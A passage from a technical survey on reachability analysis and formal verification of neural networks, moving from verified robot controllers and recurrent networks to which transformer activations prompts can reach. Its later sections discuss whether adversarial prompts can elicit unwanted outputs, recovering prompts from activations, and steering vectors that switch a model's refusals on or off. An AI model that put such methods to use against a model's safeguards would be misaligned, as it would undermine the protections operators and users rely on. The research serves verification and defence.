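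Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, put the practical limit for verified controllers at a few hundred neurons. The generative models that now plan robots' movements often have millions of neurons, too many to verify directly. They instead take one plan at a time from the large model and train a small network, with at most 100 neurons, to follow such plans. They then verify the small network and the plant together for that fixed plan, using linear relaxation over the whole horizon at once.

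Nath and colleagues apply this to a quadcopter, a nonlinear plant with 12 state variables, far too many for a grid. The proof covers every initial state in a given box and every disturbance within the stated bounds, but not new plans from the large model. The robot therefore chooses from a library of verified plans, imitating the large model's choices where this is safe.

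## A recurrent network whose activations are the state

The controllers in the previous section kept nothing from one step to the next. A recurrent network keeps its vector of activations and updates it with each new input. With $n$ neurons and $m$ inputs, the simplest kind follows the rule

$$h(t+1) = \sigma\big(Wh(t) + Bu(t)\big),$$

where $h$ holds the activations, $W$ the weights between neurons and $B$ the input weights, and $\sigma$ applies a function such as tanh or ReLU to each coordinate. The network is now the whole system, the activations are its state, and a new input arrives at every step.

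In a recurrent network, every activation carries over to the next step, so the state has as many dimensions as the network has neurons. The cart in the previous section had a controller with 600 neurons but only four state variables, so an algorithm could discard the activations after each step and keep a four-dimensional box. For a recurrent network with just ten neurons, a grid with 100 cells per axis would have $10^{20}$ cells.

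Another approach is to unroll the network, which means writing $T$ steps as one feedforward network with a separate copy of all the neurons for each step. Unrolling 100 neurons for 20 steps gives 2,000 neurons. For ReLUs, the number of activity patterns can grow exponentially with this total, so analysis becomes hard when either the network is large or the horizon is long. Without a limit on the horizon, no algorithm can decide reachability for every recurrent ReLU network, because such networks can simulate Turing machines.

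Answering some questions about the reachable set is much easier than computing it. In the 1990s, control theorists found simple algebraic tests for whether the set has any volume and whether it is the whole state space.

### Whether the set has any volume

Albertini and Dai Pra, in *Forward Accessibility for Recurrent Neural Networks*, call a system forward accessible if, from every initial state, the reachable set over all finite times contains an open set. In other words, the inputs can move the state in every direction, at least somewhere. Their theorem for discrete time makes three assumptions about $\sigma$ and the rows $b_1, \dots, b_n$ of $B$:

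1. $\sigma$ is differentiable, and its derivative is never zero.
2. No row $b_i$ is zero.
3. For every $k$ from 1 to $n$ and all real numbers $a_1, \dots, a_n$, the functions $u \mapsto \prod_{i \in I} \sigma'(a_i + b_i u)$, one for each set $I$ of $k$ neurons, are linearly independent.

Under these assumptions, the network is forward accessible if and only if

$$\operatorname{rank}\,[\,W \;\; B\,] = n.$$

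The rank condition is necessary because the vector $Wh + Bu$ always lies in the span of the columns of $W$ and $B$. If that span has fewer than $n$ dimensions, $\sigma$ maps it to a curved surface that also has fewer than $n$ dimensions, and the state stays on this surface after the first step. For the converse, Albertini and Dai Pra differentiate the state after $n$ steps with respect to the inputs and show that the resulting matrix has rank $n$ for some input sequence. Small changes to those inputs can therefore move the state in any direction.

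The condition is weaker than the rank test for linear systems, which uses $B, WB, \dots, W^{n-1}B$. Take two neurons that share one input:

$$h_1(t+1) = \tanh(h_1(t) + u(t)), \qquad h_2(t+1) = \tanh(h_2(t) + 2u(t)).$$

Without the tanh, a state that starts at the origin would stay on the line $h_2 = 2h_1$ forever. With it, the network is forward accessible. At the second step, the tanh acts on the sums $z_1 = \tanh u(0) + u(1)$ and $z_2 = \tanh 2u(0) + 2u(1)$, which satisfy

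$$z_2 - 2z_1 = \tanh 2u(0) - 2\tanh u(0).$$

The first input therefore sets the distance from the line, and the second moves the state parallel to it.

For tanh, the three assumptions hold for all but exceptional choices of $B$. Albertini and Dai Pra conjecture that with one input, nonzero input weights with different absolute values are enough, and they say they have checked this for up to four neurons. For arctan with one input and four or more neurons, the third assumption always fails, because the reciprocal of arctan's derivative is a quadratic polynomial and any four quadratic polynomials in one variable are linearly dependent. The theorem doesn't cover ReLU either, because its derivative is zero for negative arguments.

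The theorem allows inputs of any size, but for tanh the reachable set still has positive volume if the inputs must lie in a box. The determinants in the proof are analytic functions of the inputs, so they can't vanish throughout a box without vanishing everywhere. The volume may be tiny, however. In the two-neuron example with inputs in $[-1, 1]$, $z_2 - 2z_1$ ranges over about $\pm 0.56$. With inputs in $[-0.1, 0.1]$, it ranges over $\pm 0.002$, while $z_1$ ranges over $\pm 0.2$. The set reachable after two steps is then roughly 500 times as long as it is wide, even though the rank of $[\,W \;\; B\,]$ is the same in both cases.

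### Whether every state is reachable

After one step of a discrete-time tanh network, every activation lies strictly between −1 and 1, so the network cannot reach states outside that range and is not controllable in the classical sense. In the corresponding continuous-time model, $\dot{x} = \sigma(Wx + Bu)$, the tanh limits how fast the state changes but not how far it can go.

Sontag and Sussmann (1997), in *Complete Controllability of Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks*, prove that under a mild condition on $B$ this system can go from any state to any other, whatever $W$ is. Sontag and Qiao, in *Further Results on Controllability of Recurrent Neural Networks*, restate the exact conditions. Every row of $B$ must be nonzero, and no two rows may be equal or opposite. The function $\sigma$ must be Lipschitz (its slope must be bounded) and odd, and it must approach a positive limit $\sigma_\infty$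 without reaching it. It must also satisfy

$$\lim_{s \to \infty} \frac{\sigma_\infty - \sigma(a + bs)}{\sigma_\infty - \sigma(s)} = 0 \qquad \text{for all } a \text{ and all } b > 1.$$

This last condition requires the activation to approach its limit quickly. It holds for tanh, where the remaining gap shrinks exponentially, but fails for arctan, where the gap shrinks like $1/s$ and the ratio tends to $1/b$.

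The condition on rows prevents two neurons from receiving identical inputs. If rows 1 and 2 are equal, the input adds the same amount to both neurons' sums and can't change which sum is larger. As long as the first neuron's sum is larger, the difference $x_1 - x_2$ can't decrease for any input. Sontag and Qiao use this to show that the row condition is equivalent to a stronger form of controllability, in which the states near any given state can be steered to one another without a long detour. When the condition fails, a network may still be controllable using long detours. Sontag and Qiao solve this case for two neurons with one input and call the general problem very difficult.

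Checking the rows of $B$ takes very little computation, even for a large network. When the theorem applies, the reachable set over an unbounded horizon is the entire space, so it doesn't have to be computed. But the theorem doesn't limit the time or the size of the inputs needed. For example, the single neuron $\dot{x} = \tanh(-x + u)$ satisfies all the conditions, but if the input can't exceed 1 in absolute value, a state that starts at 0 never leaves $[-1, 1]$, because at $x = 1$ even the largest input only holds it in place.

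Later research has also looked for the inputs themselves. In *On the control of recurrent neural networks using constant inputs* (2024), Tamekue, Chen and Ching study how to steer continuous-time models of brain activity with constant or piecewise constant inputs, because some devices that stimulate the brain through the scalp deliver such signals.

### Exact sets for small ReLU networks

A security claim usually comes with a bound on the inputs and a limit on the number of steps, so it depends on the shape of the reachable set. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks via Hybrid Zonotopes*, compute this shape exactly for small ReLU networks. They use the hybrid zonotopes of the previous section, in which each undecided neuron has a binary variable for whether it is active.

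In this setting, one recurrent network imitates the plant and another imitates the controller. Together they form a single network that feeds each output back as the next input. The hidden activations start at zero and no outside input arrives later, so the only uncertainty is the initial value of the plant's variables, $x_1$.

Because $x_{t+1}$ depends on the hidden activations as well as on $x_t$, the next set can't be computed from the set of possible values of $x_t$ alone. Zhang and Xu therefore express every activation in terms of the initial point $x_1$. When a layer combines its own previous activations with the current output of the layer below, their method pairs only values that come from the same $x_1$. This gives the exact set of pairs $(x_1, x_t)$ for each step. Restricting $x_1$ to an initial set gives the forward reachable set, and restricting $x_t$ to a target set gives the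 backward one.

Each neuron that is undecided at some step adds four continuous variables, one binary variable and three equations. The description therefore grows in proportion to the number of undecided neurons over the whole horizon. Answering a question about the set still requires solving a mixed-integer program.

To limit the number of binary variables, Zhang and Xu keep the exact description for only a fixed number of undecided neurons and use the enclosing triangles from the previous section for the others. If a neuron's sum lies between $\alpha < 0$ and $\beta > 0$, its triangle has area $-\alpha\beta/2$. They rank the neurons from all layers and steps together by this area and keep the exact description for those with the largest triangles. The result is always an outer approximation, and raising the limit can only shrink it. However, the area measures only the error at the neuron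 itself. A neuron with a small triangle may still have a large effect on the final set if later weights magnify its error.

Zhang and Xu test two small networks. One has ten hidden neurons and is trained to imitate a controlled double integrator. The other is trained to imitate two carts joined by springs, with four neurons for the plant and eight for the controller. The number of undecided neurons rises from three at step 2 to nine at step 5, so the exact set at step 5 needs nine binary variables. They compare it with a relaxed version that has two, but don't report computing times. They also find the initial states that lead into a chosen unsafe region at step 5. The sets are exact for the trained networks, but a guarantee for real carts would also need a bound on how far the networks depart from the real dynamics.

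This method could easily handle a free input at every step, because a box of $m$ inputs adds only $m$ continuous variables per step. But the inputs would probably leave more neurons undecided, because each one widens the range of every sum it enters.

### Other ways to verify recurrent networks

Zhang and Xu describe several earlier methods for networks that don't feed their output back as input. Unrolling allows the use of verifiers for feedforward networks but scales poorly with the number of steps. In 2023, Tran and colleagues avoided unrolling by passing star sets (convex sets described by linear constraints on a list of coefficients) from step to step, and in 2025 Choi and colleagues introduced a sparse version that scales better. According to Zhang and Xu, these methods compute only forward sets.

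In 2020, Jacoby, Barrett and Katz instead looked for an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves, and used it to replace the recurrent network with a smaller feedforward one. The analysis then no longer grows with the horizon in the same way. But Zhang and Xu note that the invariant may be too loose to settle the question.

Computing a good invariant can also be hard. Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility*, look for a region in which a controller can keep the state forever, when a ReLU network predicts the plant's next state. Their method solves optimisation problems whose size grows only linearly with the number of neurons. But it also divides the state space into boxes, so, like a grid, it scales poorly with the number of state variables, and in a recurrent network every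 neuron is a state variable.

### Monotone networks

Some networks have a structure that makes good bounds easy to compute at any size. A network is monotone if raising any activation or input can never lower any activation at the next step. This holds whenever $W$ and $B$ have no negative entries and $\sigma$ never decreases. The smallest example has one neuron:

$$h(t+1) = \tanh\big(0.5\,h(t) + u(t)\big), \qquad h(0) = 0, \qquad u(t) \in [-1, 1].$$

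The largest possible state after each step comes from the previous largest state and the input 1, and the smallest comes from the previous smallest state and the input −1. Since tanh is continuous, the network can also reach every state in between, so the reachable set is exactly the interval $[-r_t, r_t]$, where $r_0 = 0$ and $r_{t+1} = \tanh(0.5\,r_t + 1)$. The half-widths are 0.762, 0.881 and 0.894 after one, two and three steps, and they converge to about 0.895. The interval $[-0.9, 0.9]$ is also invariant, because $\tanh(0.45 + 1)$ is less than 0.896. This one calculation proves that the state stays below 0.9 at every horizon.

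If a network is monotone and its initial state is known, running it with every input at its maximum gives the largest value of every neuron at every step, and running it with every input at its minimum gives the smallest. Interval analysis, which was very loose for the controllers in the previous section, gives the smallest box that contains the reachable set of a monotone network. The two runs also give the exact range of any weighted sum of the activations whose weights are all positive. If such a sum can exceed a safety limit, setting every input to its maximum makes it do so.

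But the smallest box can still contain many unreachable states. The two-neuron network from earlier in this section is monotone. After one step from the origin with inputs in $[-1, 1]$, its reachable set is the curve $(\tanh u, \tanh 2u)$, while the box has corners at $(\pm 0.762, \pm 0.964)$. Two of these corners are reachable, but the two where the activations have opposite signs are far from any reachable state.

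### Bounding a network by a monotone one

Most trained networks have weights of both signs. For tanh networks that start at 0 with inputs in $[-1, 1]$, it is still possible to construct a monotone system that bounds the network:

$$r(t+1) = \tanh\big(|W|\,r(t) + |B|\,\mathbf{1}\big), \qquad r(0) = 0.$$

Here $|W|$ and $|B|$ contain the absolute values of the weights, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. No neuron's activation can exceed the corresponding entry of $r(t)$ in absolute value. One run of this system gives an outer approximation for every neuron, but ignores all cancellation between positive and negative weights.

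Suppose two neurons both compute $\tanh(u)$, and a third computes the tanh of their difference, so its activation is always 0. The bounding system adds the two activations instead of subtracting them and gives the third neuron a bound of $\tanh(2 \times 0.762) = 0.909$. If 0.9 were a danger threshold, this would be a false alarm. If the network were monotone, its own extreme run would show whether it could cross the threshold. Here the extreme run belongs to the bounding system, and there may be no input that makes the real network reproduce it.

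The loss tends to grow with the size of the network. For example, a network might have 10,000 neurons whose weights to one another are 0.003 or −0.003 at random, and a single input that enters every neuron with weight 0.01. The absolute values of the weights between neurons then sum to 30 for each neuron. The bounds for each neuron are 0.01 after one step, 0.30 after two and almost exactly 1 after three, which is no tighter than the bound the tanh already guarantees.

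### Contracting networks

That same network is contracting, meaning that two runs with the same inputs get closer by at least a fixed factor $\rho < 1$ at each step. Since the slope of tanh is never more than 1, the network contracts if $W$ shortens every vector by at least this factor. A random matrix like this one maps unit vectors to vectors of length at most about 0.6. The input adds a vector of length at most 1 to the sums, so starting from 0, the state can never be longer than $1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + \dots = 2.5$. The bounds from the monotone system allow vectors of length 100.

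Contraction also reduces the effect of an earlier state to at most $\rho^k$ of its original size after $k$ steps, so the reachable set over a long horizon is close to the set for the last few steps. Errors shrink in the same way, so if an algorithm enlarges its set by at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, measured in the distance that contracts, the total excess never exceeds $\varepsilon/(1-\rho)$. The choice of shape still matters, because the corners of a box drawn around a ball in 10,000 dimensions are 100 times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

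The reachable set of this network can be mapped approximately because the network has only one input. Running it from 0 for five steps, with every sequence of inputs chosen from the eleven values −1, −0.8, ..., 1, takes 161,051 runs. Any state reachable at any horizon lies within 0.43 of the end point of one of these runs. Ignoring everything before the last five steps contributes at most 0.19 to this distance, and rounding the inputs contributes at most 0.24. The end points are reachable, and balls of radius 0.43 around them form an outer approximation of the reachable set. The map is coarse, but it covers a state with 10,000 dimensions and an unlimited horizon. With ten separate inputs, the same method would need about $10^{52}$ runs.

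Engineers can design a network to have similar properties. Zhang and Xu mention a recent method that uses linear matrix inequalities, the constraints of a semidefinite program, to design recurrent controllers with incremental input-to-state stability. In such a controller, the influence of the initial state fades over time, and small differences between inputs have only limited effects.

A contracting network forgets its early inputs, so a network that must remember one for hundreds of steps can't contract quickly. For example, the neuron $h(t+1) = \tanh(2h(t) + u(t))$ has two stable resting states without input, near 0.957 and −0.957, and can store one bit by staying near one of them. It isn't contracting, but it is monotone, so two runs still give its exact reachable interval. If it starts at the upper resting state and the inputs lie in $[-0.1, 0.1]$, it always stays between 0.946 and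 0.967, so no sequence of such inputs can erase the bit. Both shortcuts may fail for a network that has long memory and also relies on cancellation between positive and negative weights.

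## The hidden state of a transformer over all prompts

A recurrent network stores all its information about earlier input in a fixed number of activations. A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, keeps separate activations for every token it has processed, so its state grows with the length of the text.

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, describe a language model as a discrete-time control system whose state is the string of tokens so far. At each step the user either appends a token or passes, and if the user passes, the model appends one:

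$$x(t+1) = \begin{cases} x(t) + u(t) & \text{if the user supplies the token } u(t), \\ x(t) + x' & \text{if the user passes.} \end{cases}$$

Here $+$ joins strings and $x'$ is the token the model generates. Models usually sample $x'$ from a probability distribution. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, makes the rule deterministic, so the definitions from the first section apply.

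A user who can write every token can produce any string, so the reachable set of strings is interesting only if we restrict it to strings the model generates, as Bhargava and colleagues do. We can instead treat the network's activations as the state and ask which activations some prompt can produce.

### Strings and stored activations

A transformer turns each token into a vector, called its embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention moves information between positions. The layer computes three vectors for each position, called a query, a key and a value. The output of attention at a position is a weighted average of values, and the weight of each value grows exponentially with the dot product of the position's query and the value's key.

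In most language models, the activations at each position depend only on that position and earlier ones. Appending a token therefore leaves all earlier activations unchanged, so a program can store the keys and values instead of recomputing them. These stored numbers and the output at the last position determine everything the model does next, so together they are a valid state.

A typical model with 7 billion parameters has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. With one key and one value per layer, it stores

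$$2 \times 32 \times 4{,}096 = 262{,}144$$

numbers per token, or about 2.6 million for a ten-token prompt. Some models store fewer, because several of their attention heads (separate attention operations in the same layer) share keys and values.

The string and the activations describe the same system, but the string is far more compact. Ten tokens take about 150 bits as a string, compared with 42 million bits as activations at 16 bits per number. However, zonotopes, intervals and the other sets from earlier sections enclose only vectors, so any analysis that uses them has to work with activations.

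### How many states prompts can reach

A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows $32{,}000^{10}$, or about $10^{45}$, prompts of ten tokens. Since the prompt determines the activations, the set of states reachable at that length is finite, and an algorithm could in principle list it. At a billion prompts per second, listing it would take more than $10^{28}$ years. For 20 tokens, *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) gives the number of sequences as about $10^{90}$.

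The set is enormous but extremely sparse. The last layer's vector at the last position has 4,096 coordinates, so their signs alone can form $2^{4096}$, or about $10^{1233}$, patterns. Ten-token prompts produce only a tiny fraction of them.

Prompts of 274 tokens outnumber these sign patterns, so for long prompts this count no longer shows that the space of last vectors must have large gaps. However, the reachable complete states get sparser as prompts get longer, because each extra token multiplies the number of prompts by 32,000 but adds 262,144 dimensions to the state.

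A convex outer approximation can describe such a set poorly, because it contains every point between any two reachable states, and prompts reach almost none of these points. For some questions, though, the convex hull is enough. It gives the exact maximum of a weighted sum of activations, because a linear function takes its maximum over the hull at one of the reachable states.

The model picks the token with the highest score, and the convex hull of the reachable states can contain a state that produces a token no admissible prompt produces. Suppose that only two prompts are admissible, that they lead to the states $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 3)$, and that tokens A, B and C have the scores $x_1$, $x_2$ and $0.7(x_1 + x_2)$. The first prompt produces A with a score of 3, and the second produces B with the same score. But at the midpoint $(1.5, 1.5)$, which is in the hull, A and B score 1.5 and C scores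 2.1, so the model would pick C. This false alarm arises even with the exact hull, and the enclosures that algorithms compute are usually larger.

Some convex bounds hold for every prompt, regardless of length. Many transformers use layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales a vector of $d$ numbers so that they sum to zero and their squares sum to $d$. It then multiplies coordinate $k$ by a learned weight $\gamma_k$ and adds a learned constant $\beta_k$. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses this to show that coordinate $k$ of the result differs from $\beta_k$ by at most $|\gamma_k|\sqrt{d-1}$. With $d = 4{,}096$, weights of 1 and constants of 0, each coordinate lies between about −64 and 64.

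This bound excludes very little. A coordinate can come near 64 only if all the others are close to zero, and a typical coordinate has a magnitude of about 1. Every normalised vector has length 64, but the corners of the box are about 4,096 from its centre.

### The self-attention theorem

Bhargava and colleagues prove a more specific bound for a single attention operation. The input consists of $m$ imposed tokens, with given vectors $x_1, \dots, x_m$, and $k$ controlled tokens, whose vectors $u_1, \dots, u_k$ can be any vectors of length at most $M_u$. The theorem gives a condition under which no choice of controlled tokens produces a desired output at the imposed positions.

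Let $a_{ij}$ be the unnormalised weight that position $i$ gives to imposed token $j$, and $b_{il}$ the weight that it gives to controlled token $l$. Each is the exponential of a dot product between a query and a key, divided by $\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}$, where $d_{\text{key}}$ is the length of the keys. If $V$ is the matrix that produces the values, the output at position $i$ is

$$y_i = \frac{\sum_j a_{ij} V x_j + \sum_l b_{il} V u_l}{g_i + h_i}, \qquad g_i = \sum_j a_{ij}, \qquad h_i = \sum_l b_{il}.$$

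Without controlled tokens, the output would be $y_i^0 = \sum_j a_{ij} V x_j / g_i$. The imposed tokens therefore contribute $g_i y_i^0 / (g_i + h_i)$ to the actual output. Controlled tokens can shrink this contribution by drawing attention weight away from the imposed tokens, but they can't change its direction.

The next step is to bound what the controlled tokens contribute. Let $\sigma_q$, $\sigma_{\text{key}}$ and $\sigma_v$ be the largest factors by which the query, key and value matrices can stretch a vector, and let $M_x$ be the length of the longest imposed vector. No exponent in $b_{il}$ can exceed

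$$\alpha = \frac{\sigma_q\, \sigma_{\text{key}}\, M_u M_x}{\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}},$$

so $h_i$ is at most $k e^\alpha$. Each controlled value has length at most $\sigma_v M_u$, so $\sum_l b_{il} V u_l$ has length at most $h_i \sigma_v M_u$.

Now split every vector into a part along the desired output $y_i^*$ and a part perpendicular to it. If the actual output equals $y_i^*$, the perpendicular parts of the two contributions must cancel. Both have the same denominator, so this requires

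$$g_i \,\|y_{i,\perp}^0\| \;\le\; h_i \sigma_v M_u \;\le\; k e^{\alpha} \sigma_v M_u.$$

The desired output is therefore unreachable if, at any imposed position,

$$\|y_{i,\perp}^0\| > \frac{k e^{\alpha} \sigma_v M_u}{g_i}.$$

Checking this takes very little computation. The right side grows in proportion to $k$, so the theorem excludes fewer outputs for longer prompts. The right side shrinks as $g_i$ grows, so the theorem excludes more outputs when the imposed tokens have more weight. Bhargava and colleagues suggest the opposite in their appendix, that a larger $g_i$ may make reachability easier, but this seems to be a slip.

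In a small two-dimensional example, the query, key and value matrices are all the identity, and all $m$ imposed tokens equal $(1, 0)$. The controlled tokens have length at most 1, and the desired output is a short vector along $(0, 1)$. Without controlled tokens, the output is $(1, 0)$, a unit vector perpendicular to the target. Since $\alpha = 1/\sqrt2$ and $g_i = m e^{1/\sqrt2}$, the right side of the condition is $k/m$. By the theorem, the target is therefore unreachable when $k < m$.

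The true requirement is much stricter. To cancel the first coordinate, the controlled tokens must satisfy

$$\sum_l e^{u_{l,1}/\sqrt2}\, u_{l,1} = -m\, e^{1/\sqrt2}.$$

A token with first coordinate $-s$ contributes $-s e^{-s/\sqrt2}$ to the left side, which is largest in size at $s = 1$, where it equals $-e^{-1/\sqrt2}$. The sum can equal the right side only if $k \ge m e^{\sqrt2}$, or about $4.1m$. With ten imposed tokens, the theorem excludes up to nine controlled tokens, but 42 are needed. This is slightly above the bound, and 42 copies of a vector near $(-0.94, 0.35)$ produce about $(0, 0.18)$.

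The difference arises because the theorem bounds the weights and the values separately. It allows a controlled token to have the largest possible weight and also point directly away from the imposed tokens, but with identity matrices, a token that points away gets the smallest weight. The interval analysis of the two-neuron controller had the same kind of error.

The theorem can also fail to rule out targets that are obviously unreachable. In the same example, every output is a weighted average of vectors of length at most 1, so $(5, 0)$ is unreachable. But $(5, 0)$ points in the same direction as the uncontrolled output, so the perpendicular part is zero and the condition fails for every $k$.

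### From one attention operation to a full model

In the first layer of a language model, the vectors of the imposed tokens don't depend on the prompt, except perhaps through their positions. After that layer, they contain information from the prompt, so from the second layer on $g_i$ and $y_i^0$ depend on the controlled tokens, and the argument needs bounds on both over all prompts. A full model also has many heads per layer, normalisation, and a small feedforward network after each attention operation. Bhargava and colleagues describe analysing several layers with these nonlinearities as an open problem.

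The theorem excludes one exact vector, but many vectors make a model produce the same token. To prove that no prompt can elicit a token, we would have to exclude all of those vectors.

Even for a single layer, the bound can be very loose because it uses the largest stretching factor of each matrix. This is far too pessimistic if the matrix stretches a few directions strongly and most others hardly at all, as Bhargava and colleagues point out. The theorem still holds for real tokens as long as $M_u$ is at least the length of the longest embedding, since the token embeddings are then among the vectors it allows.

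### When any vector can be an input

Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) prove in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* that a transformer's map from input vectors to output vectors is surjective when the inputs can be arbitrary vectors instead of token embeddings. An attacker who could feed in such vectors could therefore produce every possible output vector.

The proof relies on the way that modern transformers combine normalisation with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output:

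$$g(x) = x + f(\mathrm{LN}(x)).$$

Here $\mathrm{LN}$ is layer normalisation and $f$ is any continuous function, such as attention or a feedforward network. Normalised vectors have bounded length, so $f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$ has length at most some constant $M$ for every $x$. In one dimension, $g(x)$ therefore goes from $-\infty$ to $\infty$ as $x$ does, and since $g$ is continuous, it takes every real value.

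In higher dimensions, Jiang and Haghtalab use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that every continuous map from a ball to itself sends some point to itself. For a target $y$, the map $x \mapsto y - f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$ sends the ball of radius $M + \|y\|$ into itself. At a fixed point, $x = y - f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$, so $g(x) = y$. The same argument works for sequences of vectors, and a composition of surjective maps is surjective, so the result extends to a stack of layers.

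Without the residual connection, the result can fail. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that for a substantial set of weights, softmax attention alone can't produce every output. The example above is consistent with this. Cancelling the first coordinate takes at least $3.9m$ controlled vectors, even with no limit on their length, because an opposing vector that is too long loses attention weight faster than it gains length.

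Jiang and Haghtalab also searched for such input vectors in practice. They chose 20 sentences from newspaper articles published in 2025, long after GPT-2 was trained, and 25 sequences of random words. Using gradient descent, they found input vectors that made GPT-2 output all 45, taking about ten seconds per token. They could fix the vectors one position at a time because later inputs don't affect earlier outputs.

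This doesn't show that every output has a prompt that elicits it. A language model's user can supply only the embeddings of tokens in its vocabulary, and Jiang and Haghtalab say that their theorems don't directly apply to such prompts. The result is more relevant to systems that accept continuous inputs, and Jiang and Haghtalab extend it to a type of robot controller that receives observations as vectors. However, the theorem puts no limit on the length of the input vectors, whereas real sensors have a limited range.

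Prompts made of real tokens can't reach the entire space. In the course of another proof, Jiang and Haghtalab show that the stack of layers can move the vector at any position by at most some constant $C$, whatever the other inputs are. Every final vector therefore lies within $C$ of some token's embedding. The union of 32,000 balls of radius $C$, one around each token's embedding, is an outer approximation for prompts of every length, and it doesn't cover the entire space. It is probably extremely loose, since $C$ adds up the worst case in every layer.

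Surjectivity also fails when the model's output vector becomes its next input. The second output must then lie within $C$ of the first, so no choice of prompt vectors can produce two outputs that are further apart. Ordinary language models feed back the embedding of a chosen token instead, so the result applies to a simplified form of text generation.

### Different prompts lead to different states

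The recursion on states from the first section would save work here if many prompts led a transformer to the same activations.

In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that if a transformer's initial weights are drawn at random from a continuous distribution such as a Gaussian, then with probability one any two different prompts produce different vectors at the last position, so the map from prompts to these vectors is injective. This remains true after any finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

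The proof treats the squared distance between the last vectors of two prompts as a function of the model's weights. Transformers with smooth activation functions such as tanh or GELU consist of operations that have convergent power series. A function built from such operations is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different last vectors. Random initial weights therefore do the same with probability one. Because there are finitely many pairs of prompts up to a given length, this holds for all of them at once. The paper also shows that, except from a set of starting points with no volume, gradient descent doesn't move the weights to values where two prompts share a last vector.

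They also looked for collisions in trained models and found none in about 5 billion comparisons among 100,000 prompts. In the last layer, the smallest distance between two prompts' vectors was 0.62 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.27 for Mistral-7B. They then took ten prompts with very similar vectors, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, compared as many as 343 billion pairs per model, and again found none.

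These tests cover a tiny share of the possible prompts, so the closest pair overall may be much closer than 0.62. The theorem also assumes exact real numbers, but on a real computer a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers has $2^{65{,}536}$ possible values. There are more 4,380-token prompts than that, so some of them must share a last vector. This argument doesn't apply to ten-token prompts, which are far fewer than the possible vectors, and at that length an exact recursion on states probably saves little or nothing over listing the prompts.

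Injectivity does make it easy to check whether any prompt produces a given set of activations at all ten positions of some layer. The vector at the first position depends only on the first token, so we can try all 32,000 tokens and keep the one that matches. With this token fixed, we can do the same at the second position, and so on. If no token matches at some position, the state is unreachable. The search takes at most 320,000 trials instead of $10^{45}$.

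Nikolaou and colleagues use this procedure, which they call SIPIT, to recover prompts from activations. When it used gradients to choose which tokens to try first, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small without error, taking an average of 28 seconds each. Trying the tokens in random order took about 3,900 seconds per prompt.

The procedure needs the vectors at every position. Injectivity guarantees that the last vector alone also determines the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficiently recovering the prompt from that vector to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also starts from the vectors at all positions and treats computing the prompt efficiently as the main difficulty.

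A security question usually concerns all states that produce a dangerous output rather than a single complete state, so SIPIT has no particular state to match each token against. As with the odd multiples in the first section, checking one fully specified point is easy, but the set of reachable states is far too large to list.

### Activations that no prompt produces

Researchers often change a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations while it runs, a technique called activation steering. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) reports that other researchers have turned a model's refusals on or off by adding a single vector. Developers may want to know whether a prompt could have the same effect.

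Mishra and colleagues prove that steered activations almost surely don't match the activations of any prompt. Prompts produce a countable set of points, and adding a random steering vector almost surely gives a point outside that set. In practice the vector is chosen deliberately, often as the difference between a model's average activations on two groups of prompts. They prove that the result still holds for such vectors if each group contains at least two prompts. An adversary could choose a vector that makes the activations match those of another prompt at one position, but the activations almost surely differ again at the next position.

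SIPIT found no prompt that matched steered activations from three open-weight models, and the distances to the nearest candidates were well above zero. Prompting the models with the nearest tokens didn't reproduce the steered activations or responses.

Mishra and colleagues conclude that successful steering isn't evidence that a prompt could produce the same behaviour. This seems right, but the theorem doesn't rule out such a prompt. It excludes only an exact match of activations, and a prompt may come close to the steered state or reach a different state with the same output. The halving system with inputs −1 and 1, for example, comes arbitrarily close to many numbers that it never reaches. The measured distances are better evidence of a real gap, although the search that produced them didn't cover all prompts.

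The results on surjectivity and injectivity concern different sets of inputs, so they don't conflict. For example, the function $f(x) = x^3 - x$ is surjective if $x$ can be any real number, because it takes every real value, but it isn't injective, because $f(0) = f(1) = 0$. If $x$ can only be 1, 2 or 3, the values are 0, 6 and 24. These are all different, so $f$ is injective on this set, but it is no longer surjective onto the real numbers. It misses 5, for instance, which it takes only at about $x = 1.9$.

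In this example, the real numbers correspond to arbitrary input vectors, and the list corresponds to token prompts. A transformer can produce every output vector from arbitrary input vectors, but it can't from token prompts. Each prompt produces a different vector, and almost all other vectors, including nearly all those produced by steering, are never reached.

### How far certified bounds reach

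Verifiers that try to prove a transformer can't produce some output usually restrict the inputs much more than a ten-token limit does. Many start from a particular text and allow only certain changes to it. *S-GBT* (2026) lets each word change to one of its nearest neighbours in word-embedding space, and aims to prove that a text classifier's label stays the same for every combination of changes. With eight alternatives per word, a 20-word sentence has about $10^{19}$ variants, which is still a very small fraction of all 20-word texts.

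*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* instead follows sets of activations through the blocks of a transformer. It targets models between BERT-tiny (about 4 million parameters) and GPT-2 (124 million in its smallest version). It gives each token its own set and uses approximations for softmax (the exponential weighting in attention), normalisation and activation functions. One test on the first layer of BERT-tiny uses three groups of five paraphrases. We could get the activations for five sentences by running the model on them, so an enclosure is useful mainly for the region around them.

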